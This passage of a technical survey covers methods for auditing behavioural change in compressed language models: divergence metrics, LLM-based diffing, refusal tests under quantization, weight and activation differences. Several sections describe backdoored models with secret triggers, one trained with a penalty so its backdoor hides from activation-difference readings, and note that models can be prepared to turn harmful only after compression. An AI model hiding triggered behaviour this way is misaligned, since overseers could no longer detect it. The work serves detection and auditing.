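$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the earlier example, rounding lowered the probability of "I" from 60% to 45%, a total variation of 0.15. If rounding had shifted the logit by half as much, total variation would have roughly halved, to 0.07, but KL divergence would have fallen to about a quarter of its original value, to 0.011. "I" would have remained the most likely token.

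In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested how well these measures predict changes in the most likely token, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where that token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. KL divergence ranked copies of one model on one text almost perfectly by the share of changed tokens. Across different models and texts, it ranked 11% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation. KL figures from different reports therefore don't reliably show which copy had more changed tokens.

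Neither measure shows whether the changes are harmful. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. Nikolić and colleagues found something similar in 28 quantized builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Among the 17 closest to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips but 0.00 with the benchmark score.

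Token-level comparison is more useful for finding where two replies part. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, scored each position by

$$\frac{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{H(p) + H(q)}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Dividing by it gives less weight to positions where both models are merely unsure. At the highest-scoring positions, the team sampled 20 short continuations from each model and had a language model describe the differences. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, these were mostly matters of formatting, such as headings in one and bold text in the other. *BehaviorBox* (2025) takes a related approach, using an SAE to group words in context where one model predicts better than the other.

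For refusal, the token where the two models' replies first differ may be exactly what a researcher needs. If one reply begins with "I" and the other with "Sure", the researcher can later compare the models' activations at the position just before that word.

### Asking a language model what changed

A researcher who does not know what to count can have a language model propose differences. Kempf and colleagues did this as follows:

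1. Collect one reply from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of replies.
3. Cluster similar descriptions and summarize each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". Drop any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions point to the same model.
4. Test each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. A judge model sees the two replies in random order, without knowing which one the hypothesis favours.

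The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of fresh prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour more in one reply than the other. Its accuracy is how often that reply comes from the predicted model, so 50% is chance. A hypothesis with 10% frequency and 100% accuracy gives the predicted model a net lead of 10 percentage points, and so does one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy. The rarer behaviour is the better target for an internal search because the predicted model shows it more on every prompt where the judge sees a difference.

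In one test, the team compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method found that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, with 3.4% frequency and 100% accuracy. It also found that the copy's replies were much shorter. The team confirmed this by counting tokens: the copy's replies averaged 68, compared with 496 for the original.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had proposed a different method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It passes both models' replies through a third model and compares how often each of that model's SAE features is active. They reported that it found bigger differences at lower cost than two language-model baselines. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model baseline and found the two methods about equally accurate. The SAE method tended to describe details, such as an increase in pipe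 and hyphen characters, where the language model described an increase in tables. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

These tests used fine-tuned models and successive Gemini versions, not compressed models. Average accuracy was above 87% for the fine-tuned pairs. For the Gemini versions, whose differences were probably subtler, it was only 63% with the language model and 72% with the SAE. Many compressed models may be closer to the Gemini case.

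Both methods also missed a behaviour that the researchers knew was there. A version of Gemma-2-9b-it fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman showed this assumption in answers to questions like what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to elicit it, and even on those the fine-tuned model made the assumption in under 7% of replies, no more often than the original model.

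The judge was unreliable here too. Two replies recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. A simple count is therefore preferable to the judge wherever possible. The whole procedure can also be checked by running it on two sets of replies from the same model, since any hypothesis that survives must come from noise or the judge. Testing 40 hypotheses at the 5% level would produce about two false positives even with a perfect judge.

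### Targeted tests of refusal and long inputs

Since everyday prompts miss so much, behaviours that matter need to be tested with their own prompts. Kadadekar's study covers 45 quantized copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while text quality fell by no more than 2. The largest drop in refusal was 68 points, in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose text-quality score rose.

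The method of counting refusals can affect the measured refusal rate as much as the compression does. Kadadekar tested one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with both text-pattern matching and a language-model judge, and the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points. A second language-model judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and using it did not change the category of any of the nine copies. The result is therefore unlikely to come from errors peculiar to one judge, although both language models could make the same mistakes.

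Harmless control prompts help describe a change correctly. In Kaya's tests, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points. Its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The change seems to concern jailbreak-style wording at least as much as harm, though the jailbreak results alone might suggest that the copy is safer. A search limited to features for danger could therefore miss the change. In Qwen3-4B, refusal of the same harmless jailbreak-style requests fell by 8.6 points.

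Input length and language matter as well. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that 4-bit quantization lowered performance at retrieving information from 128,000-token inputs by up to 23% on average. The losses grew with input length and were up to five times as large in some other languages as in English, so testing only with short English prompts would miss most of them.

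It is also possible to prepare a model so that a harmful behaviour appears only after compression, so the derivative itself must be tested.

### How many prompts to use

For two separate sets of prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of the behaviour in the two models. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per model. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes only about 95.

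Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose a behaviour's rate rises from 2% to 4% because it appears only in the derivative on 3% of prompts and only in the base model on 1%. A paired test then needs about 780 prompts to detect the change.

No test can detect a behaviour that the prompts never elicit. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers it, a random set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt.

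Sampling replies at random adds its own noise. If both models refuse a certain prompt 90% of the time, two replies, one from each model, will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of trials, even though the refusal rate hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, or by drawing many replies per prompt and comparing rates.

### Differences that come from the software

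The same model can give different answers even when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. Many comparisons run the base model in one inference engine, the program that serves the model, and the derivative in another.

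Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this on 2,400 questions with two Clef models. Their counts include any change of answer, even from one wrong option to another:

| Difference between the two runs | Changed answers, 9B | Changed answers, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
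| Engine: transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine: transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size: 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for the same layers | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit (Q8_0) in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit (FP8) in vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (Q4_K_M) in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (NVFP4) in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit effects are clearly larger than the noise, but the Q8_0 effects are about the same size as the noise from restarting an NVFP4 copy. Subtracting the number of changes caused by switching engines doesn't isolate those caused by quantization, because some changes cancel. The 9B model's FP8 copy differed from the 16-bit model on 51 answers in the same engine but on only 47 across engines. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend running both models in one engine and restarting the quantized copy more than once. Three runs of the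 27B NVFP4 copy differed pairwise on 4, 22 and 22 answers, so a single repeat could have greatly understated the noise.

They measured this on one device, and software effects can be larger elsewhere. They cite Pape and colleagues, who found that changing the engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Kadadekar used different software for the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies, so some of the difference between those formats may come from the software rather than the weights. That could matter for a 12-point fall in refusal, but it is unlikely to explain a 68-point fall.

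Caching is another source of differences. Many engines save their computations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on 80 multi-step tasks with this reuse on and off. The two settings produced different outputs in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. With reuse off, repeated runs matched exactly. On separate mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. *Exact on Paper* (2026) extends this kind of test to seven serving features, switching them one at a time and comparing the changes with the noise from restarts and reordered requests.

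Patodiya also converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them with the ordinary 16-bit code. The rate of differing outputs was then no longer detectably higher than for the original 16-bit model. Most of the extra sensitivity had come from the arithmetic used to run the 4-bit model, not from the rounded weights. A changed behaviour may therefore disappear in a converted copy, so it is worth checking that it's still there before recording the copy's activations for the internal comparison.

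## Comparing the weights

After ruling out the software as the cause of a changed behaviour, a researcher can begin the internal search with the weights. The comparison needs no prompts, only one subtraction per matrix:

$$\Delta W = W' - W$$

Here $W$ is a matrix in the base model and $W'$ is the matching one in the derivative, in shared coordinates. The relative size of the change is

$$r = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}$$

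where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Plotting *r* by layer and type of matrix shows where the weights changed most. For a fine-tuned model, the plot might show that training altered only the attention matrices. For a quantized model, it mostly reflects the recipe, such as a decision to keep the output layer at 16 bits.

Cosine similarity is another common measure. Duan computed it for round-to-nearest copies, as part of a check on why Gemma-2-2B's perplexity had improved at 7 bits:

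| Bits | Mean cosine with the original weights | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9999 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 0.9990 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.9956 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.9805 | 21.4% |

The cosine between two sets of weights stays close to 1 even when the error is substantial. If the error is at right angles to the original weights and $r$ times as large, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The 6-bit cosine of 0.9990 then corresponds to an error 4.5% as large as the weights, and a cosine of 0.9805 corresponds to an error of 20%.

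These errors also accumulate on the way to the output. At 6 bits, the logits moved by 1.0 on average, and a shift of 0.6 was enough to replace "I" with "Sure" in the earlier example. Some of that movement may be a shift common to all the logits, which doesn't change the probabilities. But about half of the SAE features that Duan tracked no longer followed their original activity closely, so the high cosine is poor evidence that little changed inside the model.

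### A few strong directions or many small errors

Two weight differences of the same size can have very different structures. Singular value decomposition separates a difference into simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and adds to the output along one direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength.

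Fine-tuning often produces a few components in the weight difference that are much stronger than the rest, probably because many training examples push the weights in similar directions. LoRA, a popular method, guarantees a small number of components because it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights. A rank-1 LoRA difference has exactly one component.

Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. Each error depends on where the weight happens to fall between two allowed values, so the errors in a matrix look much like random noise. For an *n*-by-*n* matrix of independent errors with standard deviation *s*, the Frobenius norm is about *sn* and the largest singular value about $2s\sqrt{n}$. The strongest component's share of the total squared size is therefore

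$$\frac{(2s\sqrt n)^2}{(sn)^2} = \frac{4}{n}$$

If the weight difference is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random noise, its strongest singular component accounts for about 0.1% of the squared Frobenius norm, compared with 100% for a rank-1 LoRA difference. Interpreting the strongest component of such noise is therefore of little use.

The contrast can help separate fine-tuning from quantization when a model has undergone both. Duan's 4-bit errors have a typical size of about 0.002. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, random errors of that size have a Frobenius norm of 8.2, but their largest singular value is only 0.26. A fine-tuning change with a single nonzero singular value of 1 would have about an eighth of the rounding error's Frobenius norm, yet it would stand out as the largest singular value of the combined difference.

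Pruning may leave more of a pattern in ΔW than rounding does. When a method only deletes weights, the nonzero entries of ΔW are the deleted weights with their signs reversed, so ΔW can retain some of the structure of *W*.

### Weighting errors by the inputs

A weight error matters only in proportion to the size of the input it multiplies. In the example from the first section, rounding with a step of 0.1 turned the row (0.70, −0.33, 0.12, 0.04) into (0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0). The errors are (0, 0.03, −0.02, −0.04), and their squares sum to 0.0029.

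Suppose the four inputs have mean squares of 1, 1, 1 and 25 and are uncorrelated, in the sense that the product of any two averages zero. The expected squared error in the output is then

$$0.03^2 \times 1 + 0.02^2 \times 1 + 0.04^2 \times 25 = 0.0413$$

The smallest weight contributes 0.0400 of this, or 97%, although its own error is only 0.04.

If inputs are correlated, the errors from their weights can also cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose the product of the second and fourth inputs averages 4.5. This adds 2 × 0.03 × (−0.04) × 4.5 = −0.0108 to the expected squared error, lowering it to 0.0305.

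Gupte and colleagues call the general quantity perturbation energy. For an input vector *x*, the change in the output is ΔW*x*, and its squared length is $x^\top \Delta W^\top \Delta W x$. Because $x^\top M x$ equals the trace of $M x x^\top$ for any square matrix *M*, averaging over inputs gives

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

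The diagonal of Σ holds the mean squares of the inputs, and the other entries hold the averages of their pairwise products. If Σ has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the same quantity is $\sum_i \lambda_i \|\Delta W v_i\|^2$, so errors count for more along directions in which the inputs are large. Gupte and colleagues use this quantity to bound how much worse a frozen SAE's reconstructions can get after pruning.

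Three pruning methods differ in how much of the formula's Σ they use. Magnitude pruning ignores Σ, treating all inputs as equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal. SparseGPT, which prunes one layer at a time, approximates the full matrix and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the deletions.

The example row shows the consequences of deleting one weight, with 4.5 again as the average product of the second and fourth inputs:

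| Method | Change to the row | Squared weight change | Expected squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Delete 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0400 |
| Wanda | Delete 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Using all of Σ | Delete 0.04 and move −0.33 to −0.15 | 0.0340 | 0.0076 |

Of these three derivatives, the one whose weights changed most shows the smallest change in output. Ranking them by weight difference would give the reverse of their order by output change.

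Gupte and colleagues measured perturbation energy in Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity:

| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 57.4 | 31.9 | 26.7 |
| 9–17 | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| 18–25 | 53.7 | 26.5 | 25.0 |

The methods rank as the theory predicts, but the layers do not. The middle layers have the lowest energy, yet their frozen SAEs suffered the most. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to errors passed on from earlier layers. The energy of a layer leaves those out, as one can see by writing *x′* for the input that the layer receives in the compressed model:

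$$W'x' - Wx = \Delta W x' + W(x' - x)$$

The first term comes from the layer's own changed weights and the second from everything before it, so a layer with no weight error can still produce a badly wrong output.

### Errors of equal size can have opposite effects

Even a good measure of size may fail to predict behaviour. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model that they had prompted to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the resulting models named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control models trained on sequences from a neutral copy.

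They then quantized the models to 4 bits with two methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by less than 4%. HQQ raised the panda probability to about 64% and NF4 lowered it to about 29%, while the controls stayed near 17%. Shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights changed the preference, measured as the gap from the controls, to anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength.

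Quantization had not erased the fine-tuning, since more than 99% of the original weight difference between the fine-tuned model and its base remained after Masud and Shefa quantized both. A preference learned from text that openly praised pandas was also less fragile. Neither quantizer changed it much, although training had been stopped when it was about as strong as the more fragile preference was before quantization.

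Masud and Shefa compared unweighted error sizes, but shuffling errors among inputs can change the perturbation energy. Even so, perturbation energy could not have predicted the direction of the shift, because it is the same for ΔW and −ΔW, which had opposite estimated effects in Kaya's test.

In Kaya's other copies, the general damage from rounding is only loosely tied to refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 format worsened the prediction of reference text almost twice as much as the standard 4-bit format did, but it lowered the harmful-reply rate by 0.7 points, while the standard format raised it by 6.2. Adding half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B barely affected its predictions but reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

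### Restoring the weights one block at a time

A more direct way to find the part of ΔW that matters is to put the base model's weights back into one block of the derivative, leave the rest compressed and measure the behaviour again. A block can be a layer, an attention part or a single matrix. The recovery from restoring a set of blocks *S* is

$$R(S) = \frac{b_S - b_{\text{derivative}}}{b_{\text{base}} - b_{\text{derivative}}}$$

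where *b* is the rate of the behaviour. If the base model refuses 60% of requests, the derivative 40%, and the derivative with layer 10 restored 45%, then layer 10 recovers 25% of the change.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, ran this test on nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. They rounded each model to 4 bits, then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured the average score on 22 tasks. In their tests, 8 bits was nearly lossless. The best single layer recovered from 3.9% of the lost score in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 50.9% in Mistral-7B. When they restored layers in order of individual recovery, they needed an average of 49% of the layers to regain three quarters of the loss.

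Qwen3-8B was the exception. Restoring its best layer recovered 39.7%, its best two 88.2% and its best three 102.2%, which is full recovery within noise. These three layers had some of the smallest weight errors in the model, and restoring them removed only about 7% of the total, so choosing the layers with the largest ΔW would have missed them.

The average score over 22 tasks covers many abilities, so these results don't imply that a change in refusal would be spread over half the network. Hu and Ramachandran also used one scale per row, which causes more damage than the finer scales of most practical formats. They ranked and tested the layers on the same questions, which makes the ranking look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

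The evidence on safety behaviour is much thinner. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that restoring a few layers of a 4-bit model, chosen using the refusal direction, noticeably changed its behaviour, but it gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the original behaviour returned. *Q-resafe* (2025) repairs quantized models by adjusting only a small set of weights it identifies as critical for safety. It trains those weights towards safer replies instead of restoring their old values, so a successful repair would not show that rounding them had caused the problem.

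For pruning, the closest evidence is a schedule that Gupte and colleagues tried on Gemma-2-2B. It prunes early layers by as little as 20% and later ones by 60%, keeping the average at 50%. The schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This fits their view that errors in early layers do the most harm in later ones, but the schedule changes many layers at once, and perplexity does not measure the SAE damage they wanted to explain.

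**Interactions between blocks** complicate the search. Suppose that restoring block A recovers 10% of a change, restoring block B recovers 15%, and restoring both recovers all of it. The interaction is

$$R(A,B) - R(A) - R(B) = 100\% - 10\% - 15\% = 75\%$$

Testing one block at a time would show no large effect here. In the opposite case, either block alone can restore the behaviour completely. The interaction is then −100%, and each block looks like the sole cause.

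In the five pairs of layers that Hu and Ramachandran checked, the joint recovery was 0.91 to 1.10 times the sum of the separate recoveries, so interactions were small. But they also found that quantizing any one layer of Qwen3-8B by itself caused at most 13.1% of the total loss, while restoring the best layer in the quantized model recovered 39.7%. If the layers' effects added up, the largest value would be the same in both tests. That layer's errors apparently do more damage when other layers contain errors too.

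The order of changes matters for the same reason. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes quantizing a 16-bit model to 4 bits from the first layer onward. Llama 3.1 and Mistral lost much of their accuracy within the first few layers, whereas Qwen3 and Gemma 2 declined evenly. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, the most important layer was also near the start in the Llama models, but it was the last layer in Mistral-7B. The apparent conflict over Mistral may arise because the first study tested what starts the damage and the second tested what repairs it.

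The test is therefore worth running in both directions, by restoring blocks in the derivative and by compressing the same blocks in the base model. Testing every combination of 32 layers would take about 4.3 billion runs. Restoring the layers one at a time in many random orders takes fewer runs, and averaging how much each layer adds when it is restored estimates its Shapley value.

Three precautions make the results easier to interpret:

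- If the quantizer rotated the model, the base weights need the same rotation first.
- All versions should run with the same arithmetic, for example by converting the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers first. Otherwise restoring a block also changes the code that runs it.
- As a control, one can replace a block's error with a shuffled version of the same size. If the behaviour returns to normal in both cases, the block's particular pattern of errors was needed to produce the change. If it returns only with the true weights, any error of that size in that block may be enough.

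A successful restoration supports claim 4 for a specific block because it shows that compressing that block contributed to the changed behaviour. The relevant activations may still occur several layers later.

### Reading a behaviour directly from the weights

Some methods for fine-tuned models try to work out the new behaviour from ΔW itself. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) decomposes ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each. While the fine-tuned model runs, the method measures the cosine similarity between its activations and these directions, and flags any input that takes a similarity outside its previous range.

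They tested this on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the triggered cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67% of the triggered cases, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary text used to set the ranges.

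The same directions can suggest what a developer emphasized in training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models and had a language model describe the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B had one. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This is good evidence for the Qwen finding, but the number of directions is not a reliable measure of how often a behaviour occurs. The method also finds only behaviours that appear somewhere in the conversations.

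Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained a model to describe how fine-tuning had changed it. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. Using 4,660 of them, they trained a LoRA adapter that, when added to a copy, makes it name its topic without the code. For Qwen3-4B, the other 100 copies' answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

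The adapter had learned a narrow skill and scored only 1.25 on copies trained on news stories. Adapters trained to name the secret code instead of the topic got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested. The topic adapter worked on LoRA differences with more components than those it was trained on, but it did worse on Qwen3-4B copies in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

Neither method is likely to work on a quantized model without major changes. The 20 strongest directions of a rounding error may be little more than noise. Decomposing $\Delta W \Sigma^{1/2}$ instead might help, because its squared singular values add up to the perturbation energy. If a few inputs are much larger than the rest, as in the example row, a few directions could account for most of the output error. These may not be the directions behind a change in refusal, so the idea would need testing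 on a compressed model with a known change.

Goel and colleagues' method would need thousands of compressed copies with known changes in behaviour. Varying the rotation and rounding settings could produce the copies, but someone would have to measure each one's behaviour to label it. The changes would also be shifts in how often a behaviour occurs, such as 6% more harmful replies, which are probably harder to describe than a new tendency to talk about a particular topic.

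Distilled models are better candidates for both methods. The difference between a student and its starting checkpoint comes from training, so it may well have a few strong directions.

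## Comparing activations on the same text

The same change to the weights can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another. Comparing activations shows the effect on each prompt:

1. Feed both models exactly the same tokens. If the behaviour appears partway through a reply, include the reply up to that point.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer, and undo any rotation that the quantizer applied.
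3. At each layer and token, subtract the base model's activation from the derivative's.

Call the difference at token *t* $\delta_t$, and its average over *n* tokens $\bar\delta$. Each difference is the sum of a constant shift and a part that depends on the input, and the average squared lengths of the two parts add up:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta + (\delta_t - \bar\delta), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \|\delta_t - \bar\delta\|^2$$

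### How an average can hide a change

Suppose activations have two entries and we compare the last token of ten prompts, one of which is a harmful request. The difference between the models is (1, 0) on the nine harmless prompts and (1, −3) on the harmful one. The mean difference is (1, −0.3), which looks like a slightly noisy version of the harmless difference. Its squared length is 1.09 and the input-dependent part averages 0.81, so the constant shift makes up 57% of the mean squared difference. But the change in the second entry on the harmful prompt is ten times as large as the mean change. If that entry had changed by +3 on another prompt, the two changes would have cancelled in the mean.

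A researcher who already knows which prompts matter can average the harmful and harmless groups separately. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean removes the constant shift and leaves (0, −3), the change of interest.

### Turning a difference into words

The simplest way to read a difference vector is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the model's final output matrix to get a score for every token. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "I" and (0, −1) for "Sure". Without normalization, the mean difference above gives scores of 1 for "the", 0.3 for "Sure" and −0.3 for "I", from which a reader would learn nothing about refusal. The difference on the harmful prompt gives 3 for "Sure" and −3 for "I".

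The logit lens treats a direction at a middle layer as if it would reach the output unchanged. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer on average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to differences.

Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the activation difference into words. The prompt lists words that each repeat after an arrow, such as "cat → cat", and ends with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with a scaled copy of the difference and records which word the model predicts next. Steering the model with the difference shows its effect on whole sentences.

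Other methods train a separate model to interpret activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a related kind of model that describes the differences between activations in words.

### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a base model and its finetuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five tokens, then examined the five averages with the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

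The 33 fine-tuned models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but at the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to it. For the model with the cat preference, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

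An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. It identified the general topic for 91% of the models when it had these readings and five test prompts, compared with 39% when it had 50 test prompts but no readings.

To test whether the fine-tuned models used the shift, the team also replaced the part of each activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. This suggests overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time.

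Realistic models are probably much harder to read, as Minder and colleagues warn. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score never exceeded 2 out of 5, where 2 meant it had found only the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

Later work suggests that mixing in other data does not reliably make test models realistic. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with quirks such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to match how often models with the same quirk displayed it. With equal amounts of unrelated data mixed in, the accuracy of activation oracles fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that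 mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces, and did not help at all for one model trained on false facts about baking.

Szablewski and colleagues also distilled the quirks into students with a different architecture from their teachers. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. One explanation they offer is that a student learns from its teacher's ordinary replies rather than from stylistically odd training documents. The students were about as large as their teachers, so the experiment did not test compression, but it suggests that a distilled model may be harder to read than the 33 models above.

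The method also misses changes that don't show up on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to mention whales when a secret trigger appears. When the mean difference was read with the logit lens, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 131st out of 72,558. They then trained a second version with a penalty on whale words whenever the trigger was absent. It still had the backdoor, but the highest-ranked whale-related word fell to 13,983rd. A change in refusal could also fail to show up on web text, so the average should be taken over the kind of prompt that shows the change.

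### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

The input-dependent part may contain many separate changes, which a single average cannot distinguish. A diff-SAE, an SAE that takes the difference as its input, is meant to separate them. Its decoder bias can absorb the constant shift. In the toy example, a bias of (1, 0) and a single feature with decoder vector (0, −1) would be enough to reconstruct the differences. The feature would have strength 3 on the harmful prompt and zero on the others.

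A diff-SAE is also smaller than a crosscoder. For SmolLM2-360M, the diff-SAE in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) takes 960 numbers as input, while the crosscoder takes 1,920 because its input includes both models' activations.

In their patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which runs base activations through the chat version's later layers, Dumas and colleagues measured how much of the KL gap to the real chat model each design closed:

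| What they added to the base activations | Share of the KL gap closed, diff-SAE | Share of the KL gap closed, crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstructed difference | 88% | 60% |
| Only the part that the reconstruction missed | 30% | 60% |

The crosscoder missed as much of the relevant difference as it captured. The shares in a column need not add up to 100%, because the later layers are nonlinear. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap, so its advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

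The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the differences, whereas an SAE trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. Dumas and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained difference is noise that does not affect behaviour.

The main drawback of a diff-SAE is that it discards the original activations. A rise from 0 to 3 along some direction and a rise from 10 to 13 produce the same difference. A diff-SAE feature therefore doesn't show whether the derivative has gained a new concept or strengthened an old one, and the researcher has to check the base model's activations to find out. Subtraction also requires the two models to share coordinates, whereas a crosscoder doesn't. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compromises by keeping the crosscoder's joint dictionary and adding a training loss on the differences.

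### What rounding does to activations

All these readings and dictionaries come from fine-tuned pairs, where training pushes the activations in particular directions, whereas rounding error is more like noise. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* examines facts that Llama-3.1-8B gets right at 16 bits and wrong at 4 bits. It compares the 50 strongest directions of the activation error with those of the original activations. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits.

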